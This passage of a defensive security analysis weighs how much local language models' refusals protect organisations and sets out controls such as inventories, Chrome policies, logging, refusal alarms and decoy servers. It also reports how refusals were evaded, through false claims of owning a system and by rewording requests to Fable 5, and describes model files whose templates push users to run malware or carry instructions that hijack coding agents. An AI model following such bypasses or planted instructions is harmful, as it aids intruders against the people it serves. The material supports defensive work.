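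Cisco Talos argues that refusals now hurt defenders more than attackers, who can choose a model that complies. Even on hosted models, refusals don't seem to hinder criminals much. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, based on logs from hackers' own computers, found that hackers often got past refusals by falsely claiming to own a system or to be taking part in a hacking competition. The students in *Defensive Refusal Bias* told the truth about their competition and were refused more often. The two findings are compatible because the logs show what worked for people who could keep trying, while the study counted single answers from older models.

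A dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 concerned the same question. Willison (2026) collected the statements from both sides. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in response. Anthropic believed the government gave the order because there was a way around Fable's safeguards.

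Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had read the government's report, said that Fable refused to review insecure code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it, and that the testers then turned the results into scripts for checking the patches. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and thought that preventing it would make the model worse at fixing bugs. The government has some reason for concern, because a script that proves a patch works may also show how to attack a computer without the patch. But a refusal that users can avoid by simply rewording the request is a poor compromise, because it mainly stops honest people who accept the first refusal.

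Supporters of strict refusals see the friction as a way to gain time. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company first gave its strongest models to a small group of organisations so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. It released Fable 5 widely with dual-use security work blocked, and has since been extending access to more defenders. The security researcher Matt Suiche, quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, thinks it is better to block too many people at launch and relax the rules later. Even Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

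Strict refusals work best in a new hosted model that is better than anything attackers can download. They deny attackers help they can't get elsewhere, and the provider can exempt defenders. Neither is true of a typical local model, so strict refusals bring less benefit there.

On most computers, though, stricter refusals also hinder users less. An accountant almost never needs to analyse malware or test an exploit and would hardly notice if the model on their laptop refused to help with either, while a security analyst might notice several times a day. This is difficult for developers because the same downloadable model may end up on both computers.

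## What should an organisation that runs local models do?

Few organisations can improve a model's refusals, but an organisation can choose which computers have a model and which programs can reach it, and can limit what an intruder could do with its answers. Most of these controls work just as well when the model complies with a malicious request.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | Does it work if the model complies? |
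|---|---|---|---|
| A model that refuses | Openly harmful requests, if the attacker has no other way to do the work | False refusals | No |
| Knowing which models are installed | Nothing by itself, but the other controls depend on it | Staff time for repeated checks | Yes |
| Removing or disabling a model | All use of that model | Features that staff or web applications rely on | Yes |
| Limiting who can reach a model | Strangers on the network; other programs on the same computer only if the model is isolated from them | Set-up work and extra logins | Yes |
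| Limiting an agent's files and tools | Misuse of agents that the organisation has installed | Agents that can do less | Yes |
| Logging and filtering | Some harmful requests and answers | Storage, privacy and false alarms | Logs do; filters may not |
| Watching for suspicious behaviour | Theft or damage, if someone responds in time | Analysts' time and false alarms | Yes |

### Finding the models

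An organisation can check its own computers for local models by running much the same search that Oesch and colleagues wrote to imitate an attacker. Their Oak Ridge demonstration program begins by looking for Ollama, a similar program called llama.cpp and model files saved from Hugging Face. If it finds Ollama, it picks the most capable installed model from a prepared list. The organisation should also check browsers, because Chrome downloads its 2 to 4 gigabyte model the first time a web page uses it and the user clicks.

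The inventory should list every model on each computer. Malware can use whichever model complies, so a strict model gives little protection if a permissive one is on the same computer. Computers with several models are common, at least among servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the survey behind the figure of 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts, found that 41% of hosts had two or three models, the most common arrangement.

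Some of the models on the list may not be local. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned for exposed Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, and 79% of those it found listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If a server's owner has signed in, anyone who reaches the server may be able to use a hosted model through the owner's account. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it doesn't know how many owners had signed in. An organisation that wants only local models can switch off Ollama's cloud functions.

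An inventory also goes out of date. On 54.8% of the 7,675 exposed servers, the model list contained signs of access by outsiders, such as models loaded from unfamiliar addresses. Some of these entries dated from June and were still listed in November, which suggests that the owners seldom checked. Cornelißen recommends comparing the list with what the team installed, but warns that intrusion is still possible even if the list looks clean, since an intruder can delete entries.

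### Removing or disabling models

Malware can't use a local model that isn't on the computer. Fleshman and Lucas compared four Chrome enterprise policies, which are settings an administrator can enforce on all of an organisation's computers. They had controlled Gemini Nano through both the debugging interface that developers use for testing and an ordinary web page, and they checked which policies stopped each method.

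| Chrome policy | Stops control through the debugging interface | Stops control through a web page | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled, set to false | Yes | Yes | Web applications that use the built-in model stop working |
| GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, set to 1 | Yes | Yes | Chrome deletes the model and loses its on-device AI features |
| RemoteDebuggingAllowed, set to false | Yes | No | Browser automation stops working |
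| DeveloperToolsAvailability, set to 2 | Yes | No | Developers lose their tools |

Only the two policies that govern the model itself block it fully. If an administrator only turns off debugging, an intruder could still use the model through a web page. None of the four policies is active by default, so an organisation that hasn't set any of them has left the model available.

An office that doesn't use Chrome's AI features loses almost nothing by disabling the model. The policies cover only Chrome, so models in Edge, Windows or Ollama need separate decisions, and an intruder may still find a model elsewhere.

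### Limiting who can reach a model

By default, other machines cannot connect to Ollama, but people change the settings, sometimes without realising. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's own example for Docker, a popular way of packaging software, makes the model reachable from other machines, and that a common Linux firewall does not block this traffic.

Strangers use unprotected model servers that they find online. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker connected a hacking tool to somebody else's Ollama server. The server was open to the internet and required no login, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

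The number of such servers is uncertain. Rapid7's 7,675 comes from a single scan, whereas SentinelLABS counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days, many of which appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts generated most of the activity. The two counts therefore don't show a decline. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the number of exposed AI tools in general grew over nine months.

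If staff need to reach a shared model, the organisation can put it on a private network or behind a proxy (a server that passes requests on) that requires a login. This keeps strangers out whether or not the model would refuse their requests. It protects much less against malware on an employee's computer, which may be able to use the employee's saved login. Keeping local programs away from the model requires the kind of isolation that few products offer.

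Limiting outgoing connections also helps. If a computer can download models only from approved sources and can't call outside AI services, malware will find it harder to switch to another model when the local one refuses, so the refusal is more likely to stop the attack.

### Limiting what an agent can touch

An AI agent with access to every file is more useful to an intruder than one confined to a single folder. Oesch and colleagues advise giving agents only the tools they need. In the Nx attack, restricting Gemini's tool to its working folder probably stopped more requests than Gemini's refusals did, and the restriction applied regardless of anyone's intentions.

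These limits apply only to the organisation's own agents. In the Gemini Nano experiments, the attacker's program brought its own tools for opening files and used the model to choose between them and interpret what they found, so restricting the owner's agents would have made no difference. Limiting the user's access to files would have helped, as would controlling which programs and scripts can run. CISA and its partners recommend this second measure, called application allowlisting, against living off the land in general. It can be laborious for administrators, who rely on many of the same tools as attackers.

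### Logging and filtering

Oesch and colleagues propose a "prompt firewall" that records requests and blocks suspicious ones. The log would also include the answer, the user, the time and session details. A second filter would block answers containing code that calls system tools such as PowerShell, the Windows scripting language. Unusual activity, such as a sudden run of requests for scripts, would set off an alert. They also suggest that organisations share rules for recognising abuse, as they already do for network attacks.

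They tested none of this. The filter on answers would be a nuisance for administrators, who have legitimate uses for PowerShell code, and it might miss much of the Oak Ridge team's own demonstration, because finding and deleting files takes only a few lines of ordinary Python. Their suggestion that users be able to turn off code generation suits most offices better, since an accountant who uses a model to summarise letters may never need it to write code. But software outside the model would have to enforce the setting, and it wouldn't stop malware that uses the model to sort documents.

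Logs are useful even when every filter fails, because they let investigators work out what the intruder asked and which documents the model read. But they are hard to collect. An organisation can route requests to a shared model through a gateway, but malware on the same machine as the model may bypass it. Chrome doesn't yet offer the reports on model use that Fleshman and Lucas want.

A gateway also creates a new target. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM, a popular gateway, stole login details and mined cryptocurrency. The log may also contain the confidential text that led the organisation to choose a local model. CISA and its partners advise keeping logs in a separate, central place where an intruder can't alter or erase them. This protects the evidence but makes access to that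 place more sensitive.

### Watching what follows

Whatever a model answers, the attacker's program eventually has to act on the computer, for example by opening a file of passwords or setting itself to run when the computer starts. Security software can look for these actions without access to the conversation with the model.

Fleshman and Lucas suggest three signs that malware may be using Gemini Nano: a script that starts Chrome with an unusual profile, a local connection between that script and Chrome, and copies of the model's files in a profile that never downloaded them. They did not test these signs on an organisation's real logs.

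Windows Defender flagged an elaborate version of the researchers' program because its screenshot and mouse-control features resembled a known hacking kit, but it missed a simpler version. A program that only reads files and queries a model does very little that security software would notice.

*GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is one of the detection rules for AI tools published by Elastic, a company that makes security monitoring software. It raises an alert when an AI tool opens sensitive files, such as those containing cloud passwords or browser data. On Linux it can detect only the creation of files, so it would miss a theft that only reads them. It would also miss malware that opens the files itself and passes the text to a model, because the AI tool never opens them. To detect such malware, an organisation needs a similar rule for every other program.

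Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* detects unexpected programs changing the settings of AI tools, including Ollama. It would help against some tampering, but probably not against the NemoClaw attack, in which Ollama itself made the change on the attacker's instructions.

### Refusals as an alarm

Refusals can also help an organisation detect malware. If a program that has no reason to use a language model sends twenty requests in a minute and the model refuses most of them, something is probably wrong with that computer. An alert triggered by these refusals could give the organisation time to respond, even if the model eventually complies.

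Suppose malware needs five answers and repeats each request until the model complies, and that an alarm sounds at the third refusal. If refusals are independent, the chance of an alarm before the malware has its answers depends heavily on the model:

| Share of requests the model refuses | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 90% | More than 99.9% |

In this example, refusals never stop the malware, but the strictest model's refusals almost always reveal it. Detection is a better argument for strong refusals than some in the Oak Ridge paper, but it requires someone to record the refusals. In the Nx attack, the models refused many times and most of the victims noticed nothing.

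Some products already treat refusals as a warning. The security company Tenable markets its Model Refusal Detection feature mainly as a way to find employees trying to get around the limits on a company's AI tools. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, has a similar feature. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* checks every ten minutes for repeated blocked requests in the logs of Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models.

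These products depend on logs, which a company's AI applications or a hosted service can supply but an ordinary laptop running Ollama or Gemini Nano usually doesn't. No published study appears to have measured how many intrusions such an alarm would catch on local or hosted models.

Refusals are also hard to detect automatically. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock LLM Sensitive Content Refusals*, a search for Bedrock logs, looks for one specific wording. The longer list of phrases in *Defensive Refusal Bias* gave the same result as the majority of human judges for only 80% of answers.

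False refusals would cause a further problem. If 1,000 employees each make 50 requests a day and the model wrongly refuses one in 200, there will be 250 refusals a day even without an intruder. An alert for each would be useless, but it would be far more manageable to send one only when a program that doesn't normally use the model gets several refusals in quick succession.

An attacker can avoid triggering this alarm by giving up after one refusal or by asking only for ordinary things. Fleshman and Lucas report no refusals in their Gemini Nano trials, so counting refusals would probably have revealed nothing. The log would still have shown an unfamiliar program using the model, which is suspicious whether or not the model refuses.

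Attackers may also reveal themselves before they ask for anything that a model could refuse. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put on the internet. In four weeks, the servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only gathered information about the server, for example by listing its models or checking its version, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything.

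Those visitors were strangers scanning the internet, but the Oak Ridge program also starts by checking which models are available. An organisation could therefore put a decoy, which wouldn't need a real model behind it, on some of its own computers. No legitimate program should need to contact the decoy, so almost any request to it would be worth investigating.

### Uncensored models are an installation decision

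An organisation can control which models people install, though not which models exist. Uncensored models are easy to find. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) of the AI security company 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. A tool released in late 2025 made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

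Other counts differ because researchers define and search for these models in different ways. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2%. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 carried labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026. None of these figures measures how many office computers have such a model.

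Scans of exposed Ollama servers don't settle it either. SentinelLABS found standard "uncensored" instructions on at least 201 of the 175,108 hosts in its survey, or about 0.1%, but the survey captured only some of the instructions. The figure also counts only instructions, and a model without them may still have had its refusals removed. No 2026 scan appears to have published the share of servers running models altered in that way.

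An uncensored model can come as part of another program. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include or recommend one, or use one by default. They used a language model to sort the applications, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and 16% as tools for processing documents, which an employee might install without considering the model inside. Before approving a product, a buyer should ask which model it contains, who made that copy and whether anyone has removed its safety training.

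An organisation can't tell how a model will behave from the label "uncensored" alone. Garcia and colleagues cite a study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Some standard models comply more often. An organisation that bans uncensored models but doesn't test the others may leave an equally compliant model in place.

A total ban would also be too strict for some staff. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the single-command tool, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Security analysts may want to use such a model on a restricted machine.

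### Malware inside the model file

A model downloaded from a stranger may itself contain malware, whether or not it refuses harmful requests. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan, done for the security site Malspark, of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. On 26 November 2026 the scan found five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads between them by the next day. There may be fewer victims than the title suggests, because some people may have downloaded a model twice or never run it.

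The largest campaign consisted of two models offered as uncensored. Each model's file contained a hidden program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The uploader later changed the models' templates so that the models' output would include a request to run a command that unpacks the program. Another attacker's models contained hidden instructions for hijacking coding agents.

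Five models in 3.27 million is very few, but the scan could detect only the tricks it checked for. Attackers could hide the same program in a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, and the refusals would not stop the program. Uncensored models may still make good bait, because people who want one often have to get it from an unknown uploader, while a standard model is available from its developer.

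Since the attacker changed the templates after publishing the models, approving a model by name is not enough. An organisation should check one exact copy, keep it on its own server and have staff install it from there. Cisco Talos similarly recommends getting model files from trusted sources and suggests opening them in a sandbox first. Repeating this for each new version takes some effort, but it protects against hidden malware regardless of how the model answers.

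### A choice between two models

Suppose an organisation has tested two local models on its own work and found them equally useful, with the same number of false refusals. The strict model refuses 90% of openly harmful requests and the lenient one 25%. How much does the difference matter?

It depends on what intruders ask for and what else they could use. Let *q* be the share of an intruder's requests that are openly harmful. As before, *r* is the refusal rate, here for those requests only, and *f* is the chance that the intruder has a fallback. If the model answers every ordinary request and the intruder asks only once, the chance of getting a given piece of work done is

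1 − *qr*(1 − *f*).

With no local model, the chance is *f*. The table uses *q* = 0.2 and invented values of *f* for two kinds of computer.

| Computer | Lenient model | Strict model | No local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop with open internet access (*f* = 0.8) | 99.0% | 96.4% | 80.0% |
| Isolated machine (*f* = 0.1) | 95.5% | 83.8% | 10.0% |

On the laptop, the strict model lowers the intruder's chance by 2.6 percentage points, and removing the model lowers it by 19. On the isolated machine, the reductions are 11.7 and 85.5 points. If the program makes ten attempts at each request and refusals are independent, the strict model's advantage shrinks by almost half, to 1.4 points on the laptop and 6.3 on the isolated machine.

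The organisation should therefore first ask whether each computer needs a model. If it does, and the strict and lenient models are otherwise equal, the strict one is the better choice because its extra protection has no drawback. But on a connected laptop, the benefit is small enough that almost any practical advantage of the lenient model should outweigh it. For example, if the lenient model came with proper logs or could run in isolation from other programs, it would probably be the safer one to install.

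An organisation should choose the model that refuses more malicious requests when an intruder on the machine would have few alternatives to it, especially if the intruder cannot access the model's files and someone reviews the log of refused requests. It should still compare the exact versions it plans to install and ignore a gap of a few points, which may come from how the test was scored. After choosing the stricter model, it should delete the more lenient one.
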